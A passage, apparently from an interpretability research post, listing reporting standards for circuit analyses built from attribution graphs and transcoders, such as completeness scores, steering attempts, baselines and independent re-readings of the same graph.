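- Link to the full graph, and name the model, the transcoder, the target token and the pruning threshold.
- Save the labels with the graph. Say what evidence each important label rests on and whether its author had seen the prompt.
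- Give completeness and replacement scores for both the full graph and the selected nodes, and list the most influential nodes left out, with the signs of their effects.
- State the rule for grouping, and mark any features that could reasonably have gone elsewhere.
- Report every steering strength and layer range tried, including those that failed. Compare the group with random features, and also with the same features set to values from other prompts, since Yavuz's first group passed the random test and failed this one.
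- Say how many prompts the analyst tried and how many produced a readable circuit. A success from a set of four means more than the best of forty.
- Publish at least one other reading of the same graph, by a person who hasn't seen the first or by an automated method.

The last item would add the most, and a pipeline like the one by Patel and colleagues can now supply it cheaply.
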